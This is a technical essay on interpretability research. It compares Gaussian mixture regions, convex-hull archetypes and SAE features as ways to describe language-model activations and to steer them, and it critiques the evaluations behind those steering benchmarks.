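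An activation can belong mostly to a region whose centroid isn't the nearest. For example, suppose two equally common regions in two dimensions each have one local axis and a noise variance of 1. The first has its centroid at $(1, 2)$ and the axis $(3, 0)$, and the second has its centroid at $(8, 2)$ and the axis $(0, 3)$. The activation $(5, 2)$ is four units from the first centroid and three from the second. But only the first region's axis points toward the activation, so that region has a responsibility of about 0.98. The best estimate of $z$ in that region is 1.2, which splits the activation into the centroid $(1, 2)$, a local offset of $(3.6, 0)$ and noise of $(0.4, 0)$.

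Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs, each on 100 million activations from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. They trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth. They initialized the centroids with k-means clustering, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters so that the activations were as probable as possible under the MFA. Like a standard SAE's objective, this one doesn't involve the language model's output, so an MFA can describe where activations lie without finding the boundaries that affect what later layers compute.

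### What the Gaussian regions contain

Shafran and colleagues had a language model label a sample of regions, using 25 typical texts for each, and checked its labels against those of graduate students. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", while others were broad and covered a theme such as films or emotions. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions, but in Llama most regions were still broad at 32,000 regions. The local axes of narrow regions more often tracked form, such as capital letters and punctuation, while those of broad regions more often tracked meaning.

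Centroids and axes also promoted different words when Shafran and colleagues intervened with them. In the film region, the centroid promoted "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", one axis promoted "fantasy" and "RPG", and another promoted "television". In the "National" region, the centroid promoted words that often follow "National", such as "Association" and "Museum", while the axes separated sports leagues from committees.

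A broad concept can take up several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, have separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Regions near each other are often related. For 670 regions from the 8,000-region MFAs, a language model judged whether each of the three nearest regions had the same theme. All three did for 20% of the regions, at least one did for 61%, and none did for 39%.

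Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of a decomposition people can understand. They added up the lengths of the parts that a judge found interpretable and divided by the total length. MFA averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. This gap is partly due to the test. MFA has only two parts to judge, the centroid and the local offset, and the offset passed if the activation's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept. An SAE has many active features, and each passed only if its Neuronpedia label fitted the text. Those labels are often wrong, as Ronge and colleagues found for coffee, so some features that failed may have been meaningful.

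### Axes that can rotate

The labels for individual axes, such as "fantasy" and "television", depend on an arbitrary choice. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the ten local coordinates. Because $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix,

$$(W_k Q)(W_k Q)^\top = W_k W_k^\top.$$

The rotated axes describe the same cloud, so every activation is exactly as probable as before. In two dimensions, the axes $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ describe the same ellipse as $(2.12, 0.71)$ and $(-2.12, 0.71)$. If the original axes stood for fantasy and television, each new axis would mix the two.

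Training begins with random axes, and the objective favours no rotation of them over another because rotation doesn't change the standard normal distribution of $z$. An SAE's sparsity penalty, by contrast, does favour some dictionaries over others. Taking the longest direction of the cloud as the first axis, the next longest as the second, and so on would make the axes reproducible (unless two lengths are equal) but not meaningful. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace that the axes span as the unit, since it stays the same when the axes are rotated within it.

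### Sums of convex hulls

Gaussian regions describe an activation mainly by the one region it belongs to. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that an activation combines points from several regions. The paper studies DINOv2, an image model trained without labels that represents each patch of an image as a token. A patch's activation might combine a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals, a point near "left" in a region for locations in the image, and a point near "foreground" in a region for depth.

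Their regions are convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The hull of three points is a triangle, for instance. Fel and colleagues call the points archetypes and sort them into groups, one for each kind of property. The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis says that the activation space is a Minkowski sum of these hulls,

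$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{P}_1 \oplus \mathcal{P}_2 \oplus \dots \oplus \mathcal{P}_m,$$

which is the set of all points you can make by taking one point from each hull and adding them. It also says that a single activation uses only a few groups $S$:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij} a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ of group $i$. The two conditions don't quite fit together, because a Minkowski sum takes a point from every hull. Fel and colleagues reconcile them by letting different inputs use different groups, which makes the activation space a union of several sums. An SAE coefficient can grow without limit, but an archetype's weight stops at 1.

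The idea draws on the conceptual spaces of Peter Gärdenfors, in which anything between two members of a category also belongs to it. Fel and colleagues' main theoretical argument, though, comes from the way attention works. An attention head takes a value vector $v_i$ from each token and returns the average $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1, so the result lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. The head then multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$. Since

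$$W_O \sum_i \alpha_i v_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(W_O v_i),$$

this moves the corners of the hull and leaves the weights alone. The block adds up the results of all its heads, which puts its output in a Minkowski sum with one hull per head.

One head might have corners at $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$, and another at $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 in the first head give $(3, 0)$, and equal weights in the second give $(0, 1)$, so the output is their sum, $(3, 1)$. The possible outputs fill a rectangle.

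The derivation is correct, but it doesn't fully support the hypothesis. The model computes new value vectors for each image, so the corners of a head's hull move from one image to the next. They would be lasting archetypes only if similar value vectors recurred across images. The derivation also covers only what the attention block adds to the residual stream, and the MLP blocks add to it too.

### Evidence in DINOv2

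Fel and colleagues offer three observations that they describe as compatible with the hypothesis that activations form a Minkowski sum of convex hulls, but not as proof of it. One is that the straight line between two tokens' activations soon leaves the neighbourhood of real activations, while a path from neighbour to neighbour stays close to them. The path is nearly guaranteed to stay close, because it runs through real activations. The straight line's departure is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex hulls is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The observation fits only if different tokens use different groups, or if real activations leave much of the sum empty. A curved manifold would explain it at least as well.

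They also rebuilt the tokens of each image as weighted averages of a few archetypes. With about ten archetypes per image, this matched or beat an SAE with 32,000 features. The result is impressive for such a restrictive method, but the archetypes were fitted to each image separately, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues separately found that the tokens within one image vary along only a few dimensions, so other simple methods fitted to a single image might also do well.

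Finally, the archetypes fell into clusters that tended to be active together, as they should if they come in groups.

The hypothesis could hold for DINOv2 but not for language models. DINOv2's training compares its outputs with large sets of learned prototypes, which Fel and colleagues suggest encourages mixtures of landmarks. Ordinary next-token training has no such prototypes, though the argument from attention would also apply to language models.

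### One shape, many sums

Knowing the whole activation space would not tell you which hulls it came from. Fel and colleagues prove that a Minkowski sum generally has more than one decomposition. Let one triangle have corners $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let another be its mirror image, with corners $(0, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. Their sum is a hexagon with corners at

$$(1, 0),\ (0, 1),\ (-1, 1),\ (-1, 0),\ (0, -1),\ (1, -1).$$

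You get the same hexagon by adding three line segments centred on the origin, which run from $-\tfrac{1}{2}v$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}v$ for $v = (1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. This decomposition has three properties with two opposite extremes each, whereas the earlier one has two properties with three archetypes each, perhaps an animal and a colour. We can't tell which is right from more activations from the same layer, since both decompositions allow the same points.

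This ambiguity is more serious than the rotation of MFA's axes, because even the number of concepts is undetermined. But the proof applies only to the activations of a single layer. The attention weights and value vectors of earlier layers record which points each head averaged, and Fel and colleagues suggest using them to recover the hulls.

### What each region supplies

The kinds of region also differ in what they offer someone who wants to write a feature into an activation.

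| Region | An activation belongs if | What comes with the region |
|---|---|---|
| SAE half-space | the encoder's reading of it is above zero | a decoder vector |
| Polytope | it turns on the same neurons as the others | an affine map |
| Stable region | moving it around inside hardly changes the output | nothing more |
| Gaussian region | the region has a high responsibility for it | a centroid and a local subspace |
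| Convex hull | its part for that property is an average of the archetypes | the archetypes |

A polytope's affine map gives the gradient of every logit, which is constant inside the polytope and points in the direction that raises a particular word's logit fastest. But that direction is specific to the word, and you could find it without assuming that the polytope represents a concept.

MFA falls between an SAE feature and a pure membership feature. It has no single vector that means "more of this region", but you can move an activation towards the region's centroid, and in benchmarks, centroids have steered better than SAE features in most settings. The local axes are displacements, so you can add them as you would add a decoder vector, but their meaning is local. The axis that separates fantasy from other films was fitted to activations about films, so MFA provides no basis for predicting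 its effect on an activation about football.

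## The argument that a region cannot be steered

Regions can detect concepts well. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) divided the activations of one layer of Gemma-2-2B into 5,796 regions and used labelled examples to pick the best one for each of AXBENCH's 500 concepts. The chosen regions detected the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.937, close to the 0.946 for a difference in means.

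The argument that regions cannot be steered is consistent with all of this and concerns only changing activations. A region does not provide a vector to add, and the vector needed to move an activation into the region depends on where the activation starts. Nobody seems to have published the argument in full. Its premises come from researchers with different aims, some of whom steer with regions themselves.

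### A vector that works from most starting points

Additive steering uses one vector $d$ for every prompt. If $c(x)$ measures how strongly the model expresses a concept when its activation is $x$, then $d$ is useful only if

$$c(x + \alpha d) > c(x)$$

for most of the activations you might start from. Otherwise you would have to check each starting point before adding anything.

Gao and colleagues attribute this assumption of a single global direction to the linear representation hypothesis. They don't think models satisfy it. In their account, every concept is still a direction, but each input has its own ideal vector. Hoang and colleagues' measurements support this view, since few of the SAE features they removed had a consistent effect on the logits. Directions therefore often fail to meet this standard too.

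The premise holds for adding a fixed vector, but not for steering in general. Steering requires a rule that gives a displacement for each starting point. A constant displacement is the simplest such rule, but clamping an SAE feature adds a different amount at each token.

### The way in depends on the start

Suppose activations are single numbers that fall into three equally common Gaussian regions, A, B and C. Each has variance 1, and their centroids are at 0, 4 and 8. You want to steer into B.

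Adding 4 takes a typical activation from A to B, but it also takes one from B to C. Adding 8 takes an activation in A past B. To get from C to B, you would have to subtract 4. Labelled examples don't give a direction through the difference in means either, because the average activation is 4 both inside and outside B, so the difference is zero.

Far from B, there is almost no gradient to follow in B's responsibility, the probability that B produced the activation. The responsibility is about 0.0003 at 0, 0.5 at 2 and 0.9993 at 4. At 0 it rises by only 0.0013 per unit, compared with 1 per unit at the midpoint.

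That last difficulty comes from the scale, though, and taking the logarithm removes it. For regions with unit variance,

$$\nabla \log R_B(x) = \mu_B - \sum_k R_k(x)\,\mu_k .$$

This is about 4 at A's centroid, 0 at B's and −4 at C's. It points from the activation's current region to B, and its length is exactly right here only because the variance is 1. So the displacement does depend on the start, but you can compute it from a model of all the regions. You find the region the activation is in, subtract that region's centroid from B's, and add the result to the activation. A single region isn't enough, because you also need the centroid of the region you are leaving.

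### When a fixed vector is enough

The line is a hard case because B lies between its neighbours. C is much easier to reach, because adding 8 moves A to C and moves B and C to 12 and 16, where C's responsibility is still almost 1.

More generally, suppose all the regions are equally common and have unit variance in every direction. Adding $v$ then raises B's responsibility from every starting point if

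$$v \cdot \mu_B > v \cdot \mu_k \quad \text{for every other region } k.$$

Some $v$ satisfies this condition unless B's centroid lies in the convex hull of the other centroids. On the line, B's centroid does lie in the hull, since 4 is between 0 and 8. If we move it to $(4, 3)$, with A's centroid at $(0, 0)$ and C's at $(8, 0)$, it is outside the hull. Adding $(0, 5)$ then takes A's centroid to $(0, 5)$ and C's to $(8, 5)$, and B's responsibility is 0.92 at both points.

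In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, each centroid can easily lie outside the convex hull of the others. Fel and colleagues note that the chance of a random point lying in the convex hull of a small sample falls exponentially with the dimension. But centroids aren't random points, and if activations concentrate on low-dimensional shapes, as they seem to in DINOv2, some regions probably lie between others. Real regions also differ in shape and size, which the inequality leaves out.

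Another reason a fixed vector can reach Rumbelow's regions is their shape. Her method subtracts a fixed centre from each activation, scales the result to length 1 and assigns it to the nearest exemplar, an activation the model produced. Only the direction from the centre matters, so every region is a cone that widens without limit. Adding enough of an exemplar's direction brings any activation into its cone.

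However, a point can be in a region without being near the region's typical activations. The point $(0, 5)$ counts as B, but it is 4.5 standard deviations from B's centroid, almost as far as A's centroid is, so an activation from B would almost never be there. In *An introduction to exemplar partitioning*, Rumbelow reports that when she added one exemplar's direction at increasing strengths, the output changed little at first and then degenerated.

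### What relocation erases

The obvious objection is that you can move the activation towards the centroid instead of adding a fixed vector. Shafran and colleagues steer this way because they regard a centroid as an absolute location in activation space. On the line, this moves A to the right and C to the left, both towards the centroid.

Moving a point toward another region's centroid can change content unrelated to the region. Suppose the centroids are at $(0, 0)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(8, 0)$, and the second coordinate holds such content, for example the tense of the sentence. Moving a point in A from $(0, 3)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to B's centroid shrinks its second coordinate to $3(1-\alpha)$.

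| $\alpha$ | Activation | B's responsibility | Other content left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3) | 0.0003 | 3 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | (2.4, 1.2) | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | (3, 0.75) | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 1 | (4, 0) | 0.9993 | 0 |

Moving all the way reaches B and erases the 3. You can stop early, but by the time B is nearly certain, three quarters of the other content has been lost.

*Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, a blog post, gives two examples of steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a cluster's centroid. The experimenter sorted activations from layer 20 into 2,048 clusters, then replaced the direction of the last token's activation with that of one centroid, keeping its distance from the average activation. When a prompt ended in "import java" and the centroid came from a cluster for "org", the model continued as if the prompt had said "import org". When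 another prompt broke off mid-sentence after "was" and the centroid came from a cluster for full stops, the model began a new sentence.

Relocation worked in both cases and overrode the prompt. The loss may be smaller than in the table because the model could still attend to the earlier, unsteered tokens. Steering every position would leave no such tokens.

The post overstates these results when it calls them compelling evidence that clustering finds features. Replacing the whole direction of an activation brings in everything the cluster's members share. The average of any collection of "org" activations would probably have done the same, so the test provides little evidence about whether the cluster's boundaries correspond to anything in the model.

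Rumbelow raises a different worry about centroids: an average of activations need not resemble anything the model produces. In some models, the days of the week lie on a circle, and the average of seven evenly spaced days would be the centre, which does not represent any day. Even a Gaussian region has this problem if it has many dimensions, because few activations are near the centroid even though it is the most probable point. With the ten local axes of an MFA region, a typical member is about 3.1 units from the centroid in the local coordinates, and fewer than 2 in 10,000 members are within one unit. Moving to an exemplar instead guarantees a realistic activation, but it also brings in whatever else was in the exemplar's prompt.

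Adding the difference between A's and B's centroids moves $(0, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$, which is in B and has the same second coordinate. Clamping the first coordinate to 4 does the same from any starting point. Both methods depend on the second coordinate meaning the same thing in A and B. If tense has a different direction in every region, keeping the old offset in the new region may scramble the tense.

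### Axes that hold only locally

The next premise is that a region's local axes have meaning only near its centroid. Shafran and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe the axes as displacements within a region. Black and colleagues give a reason to expect it. A distant polytope may have a different affine map, so the same direction may have a different meaning there. In their words, this leaves "only locally valid feature directions".

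Their own experiments suggest that the premise does not always hold. They found directions in GPT-2 small that each have a single meaning, and they conclude that some directions stay coherent across all the polytopes of a layer. How far a direction keeps its meaning therefore has to be measured case by case.

A strictly local axis can still steer if you use it in the right place. In MFA's reconstruction of an activation, the coordinates on region $k$'s axes have the region's responsibility as a weight. An intervention can use the same weight:

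$$x' = x + R_k(x)\,W_k v,$$

where $v$ says how far to move along each axis. On an activation about films, this could shift the genre towards fantasy. On one about football, where the film region's responsibility is close to zero, it would do almost nothing. To turn football into fantasy films, you would first move the activation to the film region and then add the offset.

Having several axes does not by itself prevent a region from being steered. Fel, Kowal and Byun point out that a tree can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a pine, and say that multidimensional features allow fine-grained steering. The person steering only has to choose the tree's size, foliage and species.

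### Combining two regions

With directions, you can add a vector for French and a vector for sarcasm, which may produce sarcastic French. In a partition, every activation belongs to exactly one region, so moving it into a second region takes it out of the first. Rumbelow acknowledges that although her method can return several nearby regions, being near both A and B "is not an additive decomposition into A+B".

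Black and colleagues make the same point in terms of feature dictionaries. Clustering gives an overcomplete set of features of which only one can be active at a time, and they say this clearly isn't optimal for breaking a network into parts. For example, if activations varied in ten independent respects with five options each, 50 vectors could describe every combination, while a partition would need $5^{10}$ regions, almost ten million.

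A coarser partition has to merge some combinations and keep others separate. In a comment on Rumbelow's post, Tyagi worries that one region might capture happiness together with yellow and sunshine, and another happiness together with delicious food. Steering towards either would bring in more than happiness. Rumbelow answers that the model may have two representations of happiness, in which case a method that found only one would misdescribe it. Black and colleagues likewise say that clustering can make sense if later layers treat each combination as a separate feature.

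If the model represents coloured shapes by adding colour and shape independently, the centroids of a partition's regions can still be used for steering. Subtracting the centroid for blue squares from the one for red squares cancels the shape and leaves red minus blue. Adding this difference to the activation for a blue circle should change its colour to red.

Soft membership is a weaker reply than it looks, because it expresses uncertainty about which region produced an activation. MFA would assign the point 2 on the line half to A and half to B, but that doesn't mean the point combines the two. Similarly, an activation halfway between the French and sarcasm regions doesn't represent sarcastic French.

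The better reply is to give up the partition. If activations are sums of points from several convex hulls, as Fel and colleagues propose, you could replace an activation's point in the animal hull and leave its position and depth unchanged. Archetypes from different hulls can be added, while those from the same hull, such as rabbit and dog, can only be mixed. Replacing only the animal point also avoids the erasure in the table, but only if you can tell which part of the activation came from which hull.

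### The claimed maximum

Fel and colleagues also conclude that, if their hypothesis holds, steering towards an archetype has a strict maximum that can be identified in advance. The concept would be as strong as it can be once the activation reached the archetype, and steering further would push the activation away from anything the model normally produces.

In a hull with two archetypes, dog at 0 and rabbit at 4, an activation at 1 is 75% dog and 25% rabbit. Moving it towards rabbit by a fraction $\alpha$ raises the rabbit weight to $0.25 + 0.75\alpha$, which reaches 1 at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 1.2$ the activation is at 4.6, and the weights would have to be 115% rabbit and −15% dog, which the hypothesis doesn't allow.

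A fixed vector has no such stopping point. Adding 3 moves an activation at 1 to rabbit, at 4, but moves an activation at 3 past it to 6. If the vector also points slightly to one side of the archetype, the activation gets closer at first and then moves away without reaching it. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why increasing the strength of SAE features stops helping and eventually does harm. They recommend measuring how close the activation is to the archetype and stopping when it gets there.

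The explanation fits the observations, but other explanations do too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a useful range of steering strengths, and a breakdown beyond it, without assuming hulls or archetypes. A more telling test would check whether the output breaks down just as the activation passes its archetype, at a different strength for each starting point. Fel and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of steering with a schematic of the geometry. Their evidence for the hypothesis comes from an image model.

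Another difficulty with the proposal is that finding the maximum requires knowing the hull, and the same paper proves that activations from one layer generally don't determine the hulls. For example, the centre of the hexagon that is both a sum of two triangles and a sum of three segments could be the sum of the two triangles' centres. Moving the first part from $(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ to the corner $(1, 0)$ would then shift the activation by $(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$. The centre could also be the sum of the three segments' midpoints, in which case moving one part to the end of its segment might shift the activation by $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$. The two decompositions would give the same activation different maxima in different directions, and the activations at that layer don't determine which decomposition is correct.

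### Where activations lie and what the model uses

The last premise is that clustering shows where activations lie but not what later layers respond to. It comes from *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, which warns that studying activations in isolation yields "features of the activations, not features of the model".

In Rumbelow's method, the first activation to arrive in an empty part of the space becomes the exemplar, so shuffling the training texts moves the boundaries. She matched regions between dictionaries built from the same data in different orders. The averages of matched regions had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions with the highest stability scores, and 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest fifth. The model is the same each time, so its later layers can't be responding to a boundary that depends on the shuffle.

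But the post applies this premise to SAEs, principal components and individual neurons too. SAEs also learn different features when only the random seed changes, as Rumbelow points out. *Finding features in transformers* cites evidence that models don't treat SAE directions specially. Anyone who rejects regions on these grounds should also reject standard SAE features.

The objection does not apply to polytopes and stable regions, because both are defined by what later layers do with an activation. Heimersheim and Mendel, studying plateaus in GPT-2, also found that an activation left its plateau sooner when moved towards another real activation than when moved in a random direction. That gives relocation some support, since aiming for a realistic target seems to be more efficient.

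In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of its writers agrees that the post's argument isn't conclusive. A commenter suggests intervening on a feature to see whether the model uses it. The reply is that this can't distinguish the model's own feature from a vector that merely resembles it. For steering, a resemblance may be good enough. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the right direction, added at a strength of 10, contributes 9.5 units along that direction and about 3.1 units orthogonal to it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the orthogonal part affects the model's behavior.

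The argument therefore works against adding a fixed vector. When a region lies between others, no single vector leads into it from all sides, however well the vector is estimated. The argument is much weaker against relocation, which takes the starting point into account. The hard part of relocation is deciding which parts of the old activation to keep, and a region's definition doesn't specify that.

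## Experiments that steer to regions and along curves

Moving an activation towards a centroid has worked better in experiments than the argument against regions would lead one to expect. Shafran and colleagues found that it usually steered better than adding an SAE feature's vector. Two later studies tried flat subspaces that need not pass through the origin, and curves through the average activations for ordered values such as the days of the week.

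### Centroids against SAE features

Shafran and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B at layers 6 and 18 and Llama-3.1-8B at layers 8 and 22, using 250 randomly chosen regions or SAE features per setting. The model generated eight continuations of "I think that" at each of about fifteen steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for presence of the concept and for fluency, on AXBENCH's scale of 0 to 2. The score for each region or feature was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best strength.

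To steer with a region, they moved the activation a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the region's centroid, with $\alpha$ between 0.15 and 0.8. To steer with SAE features, the difference in means or ReFT-r1, they added a multiple of a vector to the activation. They tried both signs of each SAE feature and kept the better one, since some features suppress the concept in their label.

On Gemma, centroids roughly doubled the median score. On Llama they raised it by about a third, though layer 8 was an exception and pulled the average down. Prompting and ReFT-r1 still outperformed every unsupervised method. MFAs with more regions did not steer consistently better than those with fewer.

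The gain came from the concept rating, on which Gemma's centroids matched prompting and ReFT-r1. The text was somewhat less fluent, with centroids' fluency scores averaging between 0.85 and 0.90 at layer 18 of Gemma, compared with 1.00 for SAE features.

Layer 8 of Llama is a surprising exception, because MFA described the activations especially well there. Its reconstruction error was about a fifth of the SAE's, its largest advantage at any of the four layers. So an accurate description of where activations lie doesn't guarantee good steering.

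Some of the difference between the methods may come from the set-up. Each method had its own concepts, so a region labelled "films" was compared with an SAE feature for something else, whose Neuronpedia label might be wrong. The strengths also suited centroids better. Most values of $\alpha$ lay close together between 0.2 and 0.6, while the SAE strengths ran from 0.4 to 100 in much larger steps. The useful range in the Eiffel Tower experiment was narrow, and a range that narrow could fall between two of the SAE strengths tested.

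The prompt matters more, because "I think that" contains almost nothing for steering to erase. The judge also did not rate whether the model followed an instruction. The experiment therefore can't show how much relocation erases, or whether steering could move a model to the film region without erasing what the user had asked.

### Location or direction

Shafran and colleagues chose the operations after a trial on 100 regions and 100 SAE features at layer 18 of Gemma. The table shows the average scores.

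| | Moving towards it | Adding it |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroid | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| SAE decoder vector | 0.177 | 0.195 |

The SAE features score higher than the centroids when both are steered by addition. When each is steered by its better operation, the centroids score higher by 0.045, which is much less than a doubling. Scores vary so much between features (the standard deviations are about 0.2) that this gap could be chance in a sample of 100. The SAE features' small loss from interpolation, which Shafran and colleagues describe as a sharp drop, could also be chance. Only the centroids' loss from addition is clearly larger than the noise.

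They take that loss as support for the view that a centroid mainly encodes an absolute position. But there is a simpler reason why adding a centroid might work badly. Let $m$ be the average of all activations at the layer. Write the current activation as $x = m + s$ and the centroid as $\mu = m + c$, so that $c$ is what sets the region apart. Then

$$\text{moving:}\quad m + (1-\alpha)s + \alpha c, \qquad\qquad \text{adding:}\quad (1+\alpha)m + s + \alpha c.$$

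Both results contain the same amount of $c$, but adding the centroid $\mu$ also increases the average activation $m$, which is the same for every region and unrelated to the concept. A fairer test would add $\alpha(\mu - m)$, which is close to a difference in means. If that worked as well as moving toward the centroid, the region would have a usable steering vector. The experiment didn't include this test, so we can't tell whether centroids work because of their location or because of their direction from the average activation.

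### Copying a region from one input to another

Shafran and colleagues also tested MFA with interchange interventions on two tasks from an interpretability benchmark. In RAVEL, the model has to name the continent, country or language of an entity such as a city. In MCQA, it answers multiple-choice questions, and the variable to change is a pointer to the position of the right answer.

For each task, a training procedure selects which parts of MFA's decomposition to copy between inputs. These can be the region's identity, some of the coordinates on the region's local axes, or both. DAS, which learns a subspace directly from the right answers, is the supervised comparison. The scores are percentages.

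| Variable | Gemma: SAE | MFA | DAS | Llama: SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer pointer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs in every row. It had an advantage, though, because Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs on the benchmark's training examples, while the SAEs were trained on general text.

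They then repeated the test on Gemma with the centroids alone. The scores for facts about entities hardly changed, at 86%, 64% and 59%, but the score for the answer pointer fell from 80% to 39%. An activation's region is therefore enough to identify the continent, while the position of the right answer depends on where the activation lies within its region.

A single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of axes for the whole space, did as well on RAVEL as the mixture. A few global directions can therefore hold the same facts about entities, which counts against the idea that the model stores them as regions. On the answer pointer, the single analyzer reached only about 35% on either model, so the mixture did help there. But each region in the mixture had 25 or 50 axes of its own, and the single analyzer had no more axes in total than one region. It may have failed because the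 pointer's axes differ between regions, or just because it had too few of them.

Shafran and colleagues also found that adding local axes to activations outside their region often still promoted a sensible subtopic, which weakens the premise that these axes have meaning only near their centroid. In Gemma, one narrow region covers the word "developing". One of its axes promotes "symptoms" and "leukemia", a second promotes "countries" and "nations", and a third promotes terms from drug development. Shafran and colleagues give these as examples and don't report how often an axis fails away from its region.

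### Sampling a concept with many values

A steering method can score well even if it always produces the same thing. For example, a vector for animals that makes the model write about dogs in every answer would get full marks on AXBENCH. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that penalises this. It covers six concepts with many possible values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years.

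They collect activations from sentences such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is", just before the model names the country. Each method uses activations to find a shape for the concept, and the test then has three steps:

1. Draw random points $s$ from the shape, 30 for each of five test instructions.
2. While the model answers an instruction, replace its activation $h$ with $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha s$, with $\alpha$ fading as the answer gets longer.
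3. Have a language model rate each answer for the concept, fluency and the instruction, and list every animal, country or other value that the answers mention.

The diversity score comes from the entropy of that list, which is zero if every answer mentions the same animal and highest if the mentions are spread evenly. The benchmark computes the entropy once for single values, such as "lion", and once for categories, such as mammals, then adds the two to get a score between 0 and 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and the diversity score.

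Most of the shapes are affine subspaces, which are sets of the form $Lq + b$. The columns of $L$ are a few directions, $q$ holds the coordinates along them, and $b$ is the mean activation for the concept. A linear subspace is an affine subspace with $b = 0$, so it passes through the origin. The table gives averages over the six concepts for Gemma-3-1B. The affine method in the first row takes its directions from the differences between the mean activations of single values, such as lion and sparrow.

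| Method | Concept | Instruction | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, from pairwise differences | 1.64 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| MFA region | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Random points around the mean | 1.12 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| SAE features | 0.63 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Prompting | 0.67 | 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
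| ReFT-r1 | 0.34 | 1.45 | 1.14 | 0.68 |

The affine methods all scored between 1.54 and 1.59, so how they found their directions made little difference. The MFA did well for a method that learned its regions from general text and needed labelled examples only to pick one of them. It also produced 65 mentions of countries that were missing from the labelled examples, while no other method in that comparison produced more than 36.

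Unlike the "I think that" experiment, this one uses real instructions. The steered answers all get similar instruction ratings, and only prompting does clearly better. The direction-based methods also moved the activation towards their samples, so these ratings don't show that moving is as safe as adding. Appapogu and colleagues had tried adding vectors and found that the answers often collapsed to a few values.

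### Why the centre matters so much

ReFT-r1 scored best among single vectors in AXBENCH but comes last here. The rule for drawing samples explains at least part of the reversal. For a single direction $d$ with no offset, the sample is $s = zd$, where $z$ comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, so half the samples point away from the concept. SAE features have the same problem, even though their activations are never negative in ordinary use. Moving towards points scattered around the origin also removes part of the average activation $m$, which every natural activation contains.

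When Appapogu and colleagues removed the offset from the affine methods, scores fell in all four models they tested. They suggest that finding the right centre may matter at least as much as finding the right directions, and that this may favour the view of concepts as prototypes. As explained above, the comparison puts directions at an unnecessary disadvantage. Drawing only positive values of $z$ and sampling around $m$ would show how much of the gap is due to the sampling rule.

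The row for random points is the best evidence that location matters. These points are scattered randomly around the concept's mean in every direction, without any learned axes. On Gemma-3-1B, they did as well as the MFA region and almost as well as the affine methods.

They were not enough on the other three models, where random points did substantially worse. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that the learned directions matter there as well. The number of dimensions may be part of the reason. A random step in $D$ dimensions has about $\sqrt{k/D}$ of its length in any $k$-dimensional subspace. With 16 concept directions, that is 12% in Gemma-3-1B, whose activations have 1,152 dimensions, and 6% in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. So you would have to go further in Llama to get from lions to sparrows by random steps, and nearly all of the extra distance would lead away from natural activations.

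The days of the week show how unreliable an unsupervised region can be. These are the overall scores for that concept alone:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA region | 0.32 | 1.55 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| SAE features | 1.40 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 1.31 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.39 | 0.55 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Affine, from factor analysis | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
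| Prompting | 1.86 | 1.80 | 0.86 | 1.87 |

In Llama, the MFA region scores 0.32 and the SAE features score 1.40. A harmonic mean as low as 0.32 requires at least one of its four parts to be close to zero. But the affine subspace reaches 1.80 in the same model at the same layer, so the days do have a location that works for steering. Most likely, the one region selected for the test was the wrong one, either because it held only some of the days or because it mainly held something else. Shafran and colleagues found that a broad concept often takes up several neighbouring regions.

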